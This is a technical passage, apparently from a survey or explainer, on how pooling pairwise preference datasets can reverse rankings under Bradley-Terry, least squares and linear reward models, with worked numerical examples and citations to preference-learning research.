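This happens because pooling averages the win rates on a link, not the score gaps. On the link between W and X, the two groups' score gaps are 2.197 and −0.847, which average 0.675. Their win rates of 90 and 30 per cent average 60 per cent, which gives a gap of only 0.405, or 0.270 less. The gap between X and Y shrinks by the same amount. Together these reductions lower W's relative score by 0.539, slightly more than its lead of 0.503. The gap between Y and Z doesn't change, because both groups had the same win rate there. Under least squares, the gap is a linear function of the win rate, so averaging the win rates also averages the gaps.

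The averaging formula from the previous section has a counterpart that makes this precise. In the pool, the likelihood equation for response $i$ sets its expected wins equal to the sum of its expected wins in the two separate fits. Write $\Delta_{ik}=u_i-u_k$ for the pooled gap and $\Delta^{(1)}_{ik}$ and $\Delta^{(2)}_{ik}$ for the separate gaps. The equation then becomes

$$\sum_k m^{(1)}_{ik}c^{(1)}_{ik}\left(\Delta_{ik}-\Delta^{(1)}_{ik}\right)+\sum_k m^{(2)}_{ik}c^{(2)}_{ik}\left(\Delta_{ik}-\Delta^{(2)}_{ik}\right)=0,$$

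where $c^{(1)}_{ik}$ is the slope of the straight line that joins two points on the logistic curve, one at the pooled gap and one at dataset 1's gap, and $c^{(2)}_{ik}$ is the same for dataset 2. (If the two gaps coincide, it is the slope of the curve itself.)

This is the least squares formula with each comparison count multiplied by a slope. The pooled Bradley-Terry scores are again a matrix-weighted average of the separate scores, but the weights now depend on the outcomes. Lopsided pairings count for less per comparison because the logistic curve is flatter there. On the link between W and X, the slope is 0.167 for the first dataset and 0.240 for the second, so ten comparisons split 9–1 have about the same weight as seven split in a 3–7 ratio. Identical counts therefore no longer ensure proportional weights, which the least squares guarantee required.

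The effect is small when no pairing is very lopsided. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 at an even split, 0.21 at a win rate of 70 per cent and 0.09 at 90 per cent. If all the fitted win rates lie between 30 and 70 per cent, pairings with equal counts get weights that differ by less than a fifth, and Bradley-Terry behaves much like least squares. If the two groups had split 7–3 and 4–6 on the first two links instead of 9–1 and 3–7, averaging would have lowered W's score by only 0.02 per link.

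Pooling two campaigns that use the same list of close pairs is therefore fairly unlikely to reverse the order of two responses under Bradley-Terry, unless the leads are tiny. The risk is greater if the list includes pairs with an obvious winner, such as NVIDIA's deliberately off-topic responses against proper ones. Even then, the averages shift only if the two groups disagree substantially about some response.

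### Three responses

A reversal under identical structures needs at least four responses. With three, the order of $i$ and $j$ follows from the wins by a simple, exact rule. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that the Bradley-Terry scores exist and are unique.

Let $k$ be the third response, and let

$$r=\frac{w_{ik}+w_{jk}}{m_{ik}+m_{jk}}$$

be the joint win rate of $i$ and $j$ against $k$. Then $i$ ranks above $j$ exactly when

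$$w_i-w_j>(m_{ik}-m_{jk})\,r.$$

The right-hand side adjusts for differences in how often $i$ and $j$ met each opponent. If $i$ met $k$ 30 more times than $j$ did, and the two together beat $k$ 80 per cent of the time, then $i$ needs over 24 more wins than $j$ to rank higher.

By the likelihood equation for $k$, the expected wins of $i$ and $j$ against $k$ add up to their actual wins against $k$. So $r$ is also the average of their two expected win rates against $k$, weighted by the number of comparisons. Suppose $i$ has the higher score. Then its expected win rate against $k$ is at least $r$ and $j$'s is at most $r$, so $i$ has at least $(m_{ik}-m_{jk})\,r$ more expected wins against $k$ than $j$ does. If $i$ and $j$ were compared directly, $i$ also has more expected wins than $j$ in those comparisons. If they were not, both were compared with $k$, and the first two inequalities are strict.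 In both cases, $w_i-w_j$ exceeds the allowance. By the same argument, $w_i-w_j$ is less than the allowance if $j$ has the higher score, and equal to it if the scores tie.

In the running example, with A as $i$ and B as $j$, the numbers are:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins minus B's | −43 | 34 | −9 |
| Allowance for C | −45 | 32 | 0 |
| A's surplus | 2 | 2 | −9 |

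The wins in the separate datasets add up to the wins in the pool (−43 + 34 = −9). The separate allowances sum to −13, but the pooled allowance is zero because A and B are compared with C equally often in the pool.

The allowance can also be written as

$$\frac{m_{ik}-m_{jk}}{m_{ik}+m_{jk}}\,(w_{ik}+w_{jk}).$$

The fraction depends only on the comparison structure. If the fraction is the same in both datasets, the allowance is a fixed multiple of the wins against $k$, so the allowances also add, and a surplus in each dataset guarantees a surplus in the pool. The fraction is the same when the structures are proportional or, more generally, when the ratio of $m_{ik}$ to $m_{jk}$ is the same in both datasets, however many times each group compared $i$ with $j$ directly.

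The proof uses only the facts that the logistic curve rises and that the fit makes expected wins equal actual wins. Least squares has both properties if one reads a predicted margin as a win rate, with a margin of 0.2 corresponding to 60 per cent. With three responses, Bradley-Terry and least squares therefore always give the same ranking, so they reverse an agreed order in the same cases. For instance, the 36–14 result that would have made A and B tie under least squares also makes them tie under Bradley-Terry, with 44 wins each. Thurstone-Mosteller lacks the second property, so it can rank responses differently from the other two even with three responses and balanced data.

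## Does collecting more data remove the reversals?

More data removes reversals that arose by chance, but not reversals caused by real differences between the datasets. In the running example, if each dataset had a thousand times as many comparisons and the same win rates, A would still lead B in each dataset and trail B in the pool.

### Chance or lasting disagreement

Larger counts make the scores more certain. If only direct comparisons link two responses, the standard error of the Bradley-Terry gap between them (its typical error due to chance) is about $\sqrt{1/\text{wins}+1/\text{losses}}$. A's 6–4 win over B gives a gap of 0.405 with a standard error of 0.65. Annotators with no preference would favour A by 6–4 or more about 38 per cent of the time. At 6,000–4,000, the standard error is only 0.02.

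The evidence that the two groups disagree about C is stronger. A is 2.60 above C in dataset 1 but only 0.58 above C in dataset 2. The difference of 2.03 has a standard error of about 0.85, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in fifty. So the two groups probably judge C differently, but it is much less certain that both prefer A to B. More comparisons might show that one group prefers B, in which case pooling did not reverse a shared ranking.

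Published figures on annotator disagreement need the same care. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each item. On the 2,885 items where both pairs of annotators were unanimous, the crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. That looks like a lasting difference between the pools, but two annotators per pool are too few to show it. Suppose the pools were identical, and 80 per cent of people preferred the same response on every item. Two unanimous pairs of annotators would then pick opposite winners 11 per cent of the time:

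$$\frac{2\times0.8^2\times0.2^2}{(0.8^2+0.2^2)^2}\approx0.11.$$

Separating noise from lasting disagreement requires many judgments of the same item from each pool, which few datasets have. Jha tried two other corpora but could use neither, because one has only one rater per item and the other doesn't record who gave each rating.

### One set of scores behind both datasets

Suppose the same Bradley-Terry scores $u^*$ govern every comparison in both datasets. As the counts grow, the win rate of $i$ over $j$ approaches $\sigma(u^*_i-u^*_j)$ in each dataset, and therefore in the pool. In the limit, $u^*$ solves the pooled equations exactly, because every response's actual wins match its expected wins. If the graph is connected, $u^*$ is the only solution, regardless of which pairs each dataset compares and how often.

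Pukdee and colleagues prove a version of this for reward models. If the network can express a score function that reproduces the true preference probabilities, training with unlimited data recovers those probabilities for every pair that the data cover. With enough data, two such datasets and their pool will therefore rank A and B the same way, unless A and B are exactly tied.

How soon that happens depends on how the comparisons are spread across pairs of responses. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in the score gaps using a measure of connectivity. For a plain list of responses, this measure amounts to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian divided by the number of comparisons. A low value means few comparisons link some group of responses to the rest. In the running example, the eigenvalue is 14.2 for each dataset of 60 comparisons and 90 for the pool of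 120, so the pool is about three times as well connected per comparison. This would be a strong argument for pooling if a single set of scores had generated the comparisons in both datasets.

Connectivity isn't the only thing that matters in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP had smaller margins between responses than those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF, but much better connectivity to the test data. It was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for HH-RLHF and 74.8 per cent for PKU-SafeRLHF. However, PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with only about a quarter of its connectivity. The datasets also cover different topics, so comparing these four can't isolate the effect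 of connectivity.

### When no set of scores fits

Preference probabilities are *representable* if some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all of them. Pukdee and colleagues show that this requires each response to have a positive strength $h_i$ such that the odds of $i$ beating $j$ equal $h_i/h_j$ for every compared pair. If three responses A, B and C are all compared with one another, the strengths cancel when we multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The product must therefore be 1, and the logarithms of the three odds must sum to zero.

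Datasets 1 and 2 are both chains with no triangle, so each is representable whatever the annotators decide. In the pool, the three logarithms are 0.405, 2.197 and −0.575, which sum to 2.03. This sum measures the disagreement about C, and collecting more of the same comparisons won't shrink it.

To see how pooling produces this, write $p^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $p^{(2)}_{ij}$ for the probabilities that the two groups prefer $i$ to $j$. The pooled probability is

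$$p_{ij}=\frac{m^{(1)}_{ij}\,p^{(1)}_{ij}+m^{(2)}_{ij}\,p^{(2)}_{ij}}{m^{(1)}_{ij}+m^{(2)}_{ij}}.$$

The pooled probability of preferring $i$ to $j$ is an average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the comparisons of that pair. If both groups prefer $i$ to $j$, so does the pooled majority. But the weights can differ from pair to pair. In the running example, the first group has half the weight on A against B, all of it on B against C, and none on A against C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes a mixed population's preferences as an average over groups, but it weights each group by its share of the population on every pair. Pooled datasets have the same weights on every pair only if the ratio of the groups' comparison counts is the same for every pair.

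Even with constant weights, a single set of scores may not fit the pooled preferences. Suppose one group places A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while a second group of equal size has no preferences. The pooled probabilities are 69 per cent for A over B, 69 per cent for B over C and 74 per cent for A over C. These correspond to score gaps of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.05, but a single set of scores would require the third gap to equal the sum of the first two, 1.60.

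Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way to produce representable data. For each prompt, one process draws the winning response and another independently draws the losing response. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it appears as a winner to how often it appears as a loser. Pairs made by editing a bad response into a good one break this independence. Pooling can break it too, because a response's source then provides information about its opponent.

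When no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest ones in a particular sense. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{\hat p_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\log\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-\hat p_{ij}}\right],\qquad \hat p_{ij}=\sigma(u_i-u_j).$$

The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the model predicts the pair's probability exactly. Each pair counts in proportion to its number of comparisons, so errors tend to be largest on rarely compared pairs. In the pooled example, the predictions are off by about 4.4 wins on every pair, which is 22 percentage points for A against B, with 20 comparisons, but 9 points for each of the two pairs with 50.

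In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, more data reduced the prediction error but didn't eliminate it. They generated comparisons from representable preferences and from a distorted version with the same best-fitting scores. With 128 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.9 percentage points for the representable preferences and 10.2 for the distorted ones. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6. The fitted scores came close to the best-fitting scores in both cases, but those scores can't describe the distorted preferences.

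New data can still remove a lasting reversal if they change the proportion of comparisons that each pair receives. In the pooled example, A and B have each been compared with C 50 times, so Bradley-Terry ranks them by wins. If annotators compared A with B $n$ times in total and still preferred A in 60 per cent of cases, A would have $0.2n-13$ more wins than B and would rank higher once $n$ passed 65. Forty-six extra comparisons of A with B would therefore remove the reversal, while a thousandfold increase in the comparisons of every pair would not.

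### Decisive and hesitant annotators

The two groups in the running example agree that A is best and C is worst, but one rejects C more firmly. We can think of that group as a decisive pool and the other as a hesitant pool. The two vendors behind HelpSteer3 may differ in the same way.

A common way to model decisiveness is to give each annotator $u$ a precision $\gamma_u$:

$$P_u(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\big(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j)\big).$$

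*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) credits this version of Bradley-Terry to Jin and colleagues. Annotators with a high $\gamma_u$ almost always choose the response with the higher score $s$, and those with a $\gamma_u$ near zero choose almost at random.

The running example doesn't quite fit this model. Both groups split 6–4 on A against B, so multiplying the first group's gaps by a single factor can't produce the second's. But the reversal would also happen with groups that do fit. Suppose dataset 1 stays the same and the second group has the same scores as the first but half the precision. The second group would then prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time and A to C 79 per cent of the time. With the original numbers of comparisons, A would average 50.8 wins in the pool and B 53.5, so B would rank first. B ranks first whenever the second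 group's precision is below about 62 per cent of the first's.

These two groups agree on the ranking and on the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. B overtakes A because the decisive annotators compared B with C, while the hesitant ones compared A with C. A reversal can therefore be permanent even without a real difference in values.

Having both groups compare the same pairs doesn't prevent every reversal under Bradley-Terry. Suppose each group compares W with X, X with Y, and Y with Z. In the first group, W scores 1.7 above X, X scores 0.8 below Y, and Y scores 0.8 below Z, so W leads Z by 0.1. The second group has a tenth of the precision, which makes each gap a tenth as large, so W leads Z by 0.01. If both groups compare every pair equally often, Z leads W by 0.03 in the pooled data.

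*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes how annotators' decisiveness affects the fitted preferences when they all see the same mix of pairs. It assumes that each annotator's preferences depend linearly on features of the responses, and that the feature differences follow a normal distribution. Standard training then recovers an average of the annotators' preferences weighted by the average variance of each annotator's choices, so uncertain annotators get more weight than confident ones. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators value an option at 1 and the rest value it at −10, compared with an alternative worth 0 to everyone. The option's average value is −2.3, but the first group chooses it 73 per cent of the time, which alone gives it 51 per cent of all votes, so the fitted model ranks it above the alternative.

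This is consistent with the running example, where the decisive group's comparisons had the larger effect. A lopsided result still moves the scores more than an even one, but by less than the strength of the preference behind it would warrant.

To fix this, Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the scores agree with each verdict. They prove that with unlimited data this *sign estimator* ranks responses by average utility if individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with users modelled on real people, it disagreed with the population's true preferences on 8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 12 per cent for standard training.

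In the running example, the sign estimator would follow the pooled majorities and rank A first. But when each response can take any score, the estimator amounts to Kemeny's method, which can also reverse an order that two datasets share. The symmetry result doesn't rule out such a reversal, because it assumes that the choice of pair doesn't depend on who judges it.

### Annotators with different values

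Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions given to the annotator. They prove that, even with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count if comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and the model can give each response any score.

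Those conditions produce a balanced design, so pooling is harmless even if the groups want opposite things. Differences in values can therefore cause a reversal only if the comparison structure is uneven, or at least if the pairs are not chosen at random.

The ranking may still be poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Preference learning ranks this information low, although it matters far more to the students who need it than it bothers the rest. They also prove that for any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone, there is a population for which it ranks responses wrongly by average utility, even with unlimited data on every pair.

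Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real mixture, Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each part and a third on both, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
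|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model falls between the other two on both measures, as expected from a compromise. These averages don't show whether it ever produced a reversal by preferring a harmful answer that both separate models had ranked below the safe one.

### How much depends on the choice of pairs

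Real datasets rarely contain a uniform sample of response pairs. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much harm nonuniform sampling can do. In its model, each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably users choose the response they prefer. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

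Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many responses. If users choose the worst possible response over the best one 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. Standard RLHF does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of this number, about 5.5, on two conditions. Both responses in a pair must come independently from the same distribution, and training must be free to move the language model as far as it likes.

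In practice, developers keep the language model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their proof uses three responses. In a version with $\beta=4.6$, 95 per cent of users value response $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0. The other 5 per cent value only $b$, at 1.

- On average, $a$ is worth 0.21 and $b$ is worth 0.05. In direct comparisons, $a$ beats $b$ about 70 per cent of the time.
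- Both nearly always lose to $c$. But $a$ beats $c$ 5.0 per cent of the time and $b$ beats it 5.9 per cent of the time, thanks to the minority.
- Suppose annotators compare $a$ and $b$ with $c$ a hundred times as often as with each other. Then $b$ has more wins, and Bradley-Terry ranks it above $a$.

If the starting model hardly ever produces $c$, training can only favor $a$ or $b$, and it favors the one with a quarter of the other's value. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help, but more comparisons of $a$ with $b$ would.

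The distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. These distortion results are worst cases and don't predict how much utility a typical dataset loses.

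An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the 2.34 limit regardless of how the pairs are sampled, because it uses only each pair's win rate, not the number of comparisons behind it. But Gölz and colleagues assume that the judges for every pair come from the same population. When each dataset covers different pairs, the win rates come from different groups of judges, and the guarantee no longer applies.

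### Asking the same person again

Collecting more comparisons from each person can reveal which response has the higher average Bradley-Terry score, but adding more people alone can't. Suppose a fifth of users prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, and the rest prefer A 40 per cent of the time. In a second population, a fifth of users prefer A 10 per cent of the time, and the rest prefer it 60 per cent of the time. A wins exactly half of the comparisons in both populations, but the average Bradley-Terry gap favours A by 0.115 in the first and B by 0.115 in the second.

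Collecting one comparison per user can't distinguish these populations, no matter how many users take part. Two per user aren't enough either, because 29 per cent of users in each population would choose A both times. Three per user are enough, because 19.7 per cent of users in the first population would choose A every time, compared with 17.3 per cent in the second.

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeats are necessary to rank language models by average utility when users and tasks can differ in any way. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that $\beta$ is known, and that repeated answers from the same user on the same task are independent draws from that user's Bradley-Terry model. If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models, the number of repeats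 must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\Delta)$, and that many is enough.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on the estimation method. Averaging maximum-likelihood estimates of each user's gap can require repeats in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$ when the estimates are limited to the possible range, because the limit biases them. If a user's true gap is the largest possible, chance can push the estimate down but not up, and averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias.

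Aiyer and Shao avoid this by writing the gap as a sum. If $p$ is the probability that a user prefers the first model,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the chance that the first model wins $k$ comparisons in a row, so it can be estimated directly from the answers. Their most efficient method picks the number of repeats at random for each user and gives the later terms extra weight to make up for how rarely it reaches them. It needs a constant number of comparisons per user on average. In simulations with $\Delta$ between 0.06 and 0.002, that average never exceeded 2.24, although a few users had to answer many more times.

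Even this may be hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and users generally did not vote on the same comparison more than once. The independence assumption is also doubtful for people, since someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it.

Repeated comparisons also don't prevent the reversals that pooling can cause. In the Simpson's paradox example, both groups of annotators rated D above E, but one group made most of the comparisons between D and F, and the other made most of those between E and F. Even if we knew every annotator's gaps exactly, averaging them over the pooled comparisons would put D 0.57 below F and E 1.13 above F, so E would still rank ahead of D. Aiyer and Shao rule this out by drawing the pair of models independently of the user and the task, a condition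 that separately collected datasets seldom meet.

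## What changes when a reward model generalises across prompts?

In the examples so far, both datasets compared the same few responses. Preference datasets for reward models usually have different prompts, and therefore different responses. A reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, so comparisons on one prompt can change the scores on every other prompt. Pooling datasets with different prompts can reverse a ranking only because of these shared weights. If each response's score were a separate parameter, pooling couldn't change any ranking, because the datasets' comparison graphs would have no response in common.

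### One pair per prompt

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts using Bradley-Terry to rank language models with using it to train reward models. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 language models from over 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A typical reward model dataset with $N$ responses has only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. Estimating $N$ free scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons.

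When a prompt has only two responses, its comparison graph is a single edge. If only one annotator judged the pair, fitting Bradley-Terry with a free score for each response would put an infinite gap between the two scores.

Some datasets have a little more structure. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, with four judgments of each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps one of the four judgments at random to imitate ordinary RLHF data. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) has 385,000 preferences, each between two comments on the same Reddit post. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but got a higher score from votes.

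In other datasets the graph for a prompt is a star. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts. Nearly 96 per cent of the prompts have exactly one accepted response, usually paired with two or three rejected ones, and nobody compared the rejected responses with each other. The graphs in Community Alignment are also stars, because users pick the best of four responses.

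PRISM users rate each response from 1 to 100, so every pair of responses to a prompt can serve as a comparison. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses both PRISM and Community Alignment. It notes that about 2 per cent of Community Alignment's opening prompts are written in advance so that different users respond to the same ones.

Comparing every pair of responses to each prompt still doesn't link one prompt to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding the same amount to all the rewards for one prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Sun and colleagues point out that the method allows comparisons between responses to different prompts, and they argue that such pairs tend to have larger quality gaps, which annotators judge more reliably. But almost all current datasets compare responses to the same prompt, so the reward model has to supply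 the links between prompts.

### Features in place of responses

The simplest model with such links is linear. Let $\phi(x,y)$ be a list of numbers, or *features*, that describes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let the reward be $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\theta$ now contains one weight per feature. In practice the features come from a language model's internal representation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B.

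For comparison $k$, write $d_k$ for the features of the first response minus those of the second, and $z_k$ for the margin by which the annotator preferred the first. Least squares minimises $\sum_k(z_k-\theta\cdot d_k)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Sigma\,\theta=\sum_k z_kd_k,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_k d_kd_k^\top.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ replaces the Laplacian. Its diagonal entries measure how much each feature varies within the compared pairs, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much two features vary together. If every response had its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, $\Sigma$ would be the Laplacian and the right-hand side would be the row sums.

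The comparison structure is now determined by which features differ between the paired responses, and by how much. Features of the prompt alone cancel in $d_k$, so the data contain no information about their weights.

Both sides of the equation add when datasets are pooled, so the pooled weights are

$$\theta=(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)^{-1}(\Sigma_1\theta_1+\Sigma_2\theta_2).$$

This is the matrix-weighted average from the fixed list, with feature weights in place of scores.

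### Accuracy and length

Suppose responses have two features, accuracy and length, and annotators rate how strongly they prefer one response on a scale from −5 to 5. Each pair differs by one unit in one feature. In dataset 1, 900 pairs differ in accuracy and 100 in length. In dataset 2, 100 pairs differ in accuracy and 900 in length. If we count pairs in hundreds, $\Sigma_1$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and $\Sigma_2$ has 1 and 9.

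| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ in accuracy | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs that differ in length | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Weight on accuracy | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Weight on length | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Lead of a response one unit more accurate and one unit shorter | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

Both groups of annotators value accuracy and length, but accuracy more, yet the pooled model gives length almost twice the weight of accuracy. Each pooled weight is a weighted average of the two separate weights, in which dataset 1 counts for nine tenths for accuracy but only one tenth for length. The second group mostly judged length and gave much stronger ratings, so length gets the larger pooled weight.

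This can happen even when both groups have the same priorities. If the second group's weights were 3 for accuracy and 1.5 for length, three times the first group's, the pooled weights would be 1.2 for accuracy and 1.4 for length. With these proportions of pairs, length gets the larger pooled weight once the second group's ratings are more than about 2.4 times as strong as the first's.

When a reward model generalises across prompts, a reversal affects every pair of responses whose features differ in certain proportions, not just particular responses in a fixed list. With the weights in the table, a more accurate but shorter response ranks higher in both datasets if its advantage in accuracy is at least 0.84 times its deficit in length. After pooling, the advantage must be at least 1.92 times the deficit. Pooling therefore reverses every pair between those limits, even on prompts that neither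 dataset contains.

### Which differences are safe

No reversal is possible if $\Sigma_2$ is a multiple of $\Sigma_1$, as with proportional structures in a fixed list. This condition holds when the two groups judge the same pairs, or when each judges a large random sample of pairs from the same source.

Without proportional matrices, the test for a fixed list has a direct counterpart. Let $\delta$ be the feature difference between two responses, and let $v$ solve $(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)v=\delta$. The pooled lead is then

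$$\delta\cdot\theta=(\Sigma_1v)\cdot\theta_1+(\Sigma_2v)\cdot\theta_2.$$

If both matrices are invertible, pooling is certain to keep an agreed order exactly when $\Sigma_1v$ is a multiple of $\delta$. In the accuracy and length example, this holds only for responses that differ in just one of the two features. With thousands of features, typically only as many directions guarantee the order as there are features, so the difference between two real responses will almost never lie exactly along one of them. Equal opposition, which protects chosen pairs in a fixed list, is much harder to arrange for features.

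Even when two responses differ only in accuracy, their ranking may not survive pooling if accuracy and length are correlated in the data. In the next example, the responses in each pair differ by one unit in both accuracy and length, and a positive margin means that annotators preferred the more accurate response.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate response is longer | 90 pairs, average margin −1 | 10 pairs, average margin 3 | 100 pairs, average margin −0.6 |
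| More accurate response is shorter | 10 pairs, average margin 3 | 90 pairs, average margin −1 | 100 pairs, average margin −0.6 |
| Weight on accuracy | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Weight on length | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The first group dislikes length, and its more accurate responses are mostly long. The second group likes length, and its more accurate responses are mostly short. The more accurate response therefore often loses in both groups. Separate fits attribute these losses to length, and both give accuracy the same positive weight. In the pool, the opposite preferences about length cancel, so the model attributes the losses to accuracy and scores the less accurate of two equally long responses higher.

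A feature may also not vary in one of the datasets. Suppose all 1,000 pairs in dataset 1 of the earlier example differed only in accuracy. The weight on length fitted to dataset 1 would be undetermined, and a small ridge penalty would set it to zero. After pooling with dataset 2, the weight on length would be about 2.5, all of it from dataset 2, compared with 1.18 for accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, comparisons can identify only the directions of $\theta$ that affect reward differences.

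### What varies in real datasets

Dataset builders sometimes remove a feature on purpose. One of the sources that *RightDiff* pools pairs working programs with versions to which its makers added bugs. They removed comments and other traces that would give the broken version away, so that a model can't learn the preference from style. But the other datasets in the pool then determine the weights on those stylistic features, and in a linear model those weights apply to code as well.

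In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for the features that vary by training a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair, which is the $d_k$ of the linear model. The autoencoder is a small network that represents each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model then describes each feature in words. They call the features that vary within pairs a dataset's *measurable preferences*, which correspond roughly to $\Sigma$, and those that predict the verdicts its *expressed preferences*, which correspond roughly to $\theta$.

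PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. Yet PRISM's responses differ from one another mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question, while Community Alignment's differ in content, such as whether they mention the environment. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the responses were produced. PRISM sampled from 21 language models, whereas Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values.

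Datasets also differ in the preferences they express. Refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points in LMArena, the data from Chatbot Arena. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets may encode contradictory signals. The accuracy and length example shows that mixing can be risky even when datasets don't obviously contradict each other, since both groups in that example liked the same features in the same order.

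These features capture only part of what a reward model learns. When used to predict verdicts, they achieve about two thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance. The analysis also excludes questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

### From least squares to the logistic loss

With the Bradley-Terry loss, training a linear reward model is a logistic regression on the feature differences. The pooled weights are again a matrix-weighted average:

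$$\theta=(S_1+S_2)^{-1}(S_1\theta_1+S_2\theta_2),\qquad S_1=\sum_{k\in\text{dataset 1}}c_k\,d_kd_k^\top.$$

As with a fixed list, $c_k$ is the slope of the logistic curve between the pooled gap for pair $k$ and the gap from dataset 1 alone, and $S_2$ is the same for dataset 2. In the accuracy and length example, suppose the weights in the table are Bradley-Terry weights and annotators only say which response they prefer. The pooled weights are then 1.12 for accuracy and 2.13 for length, close to the least squares result.

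The slopes depend on the outcomes, so giving both groups the same pairs no longer rules out reversals. With the same pairs, a reversal needed at least four responses in a fixed list, but with features it needs only two. Suppose both groups judge the same pairs, and the responses in each pair differ by one unit in either accuracy or length. The first group's weights are 4.1 on accuracy and 2 on length, and the second group's are 0.1 and 0. A response that is one unit more accurate and two units shorter than another leads by 0.1 in each dataset. The pooled weights are 1.12 and 0.80, so it trails by 0.48 after pooling.

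The logistic loss also has no minimum at finite weights if some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly. That is hard to avoid when features outnumber comparisons, as they would if someone fitted 8,192 weights to the 5,386 pairs in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. A penalty or early stopping then has to determine the fitted weights.

### Neural networks

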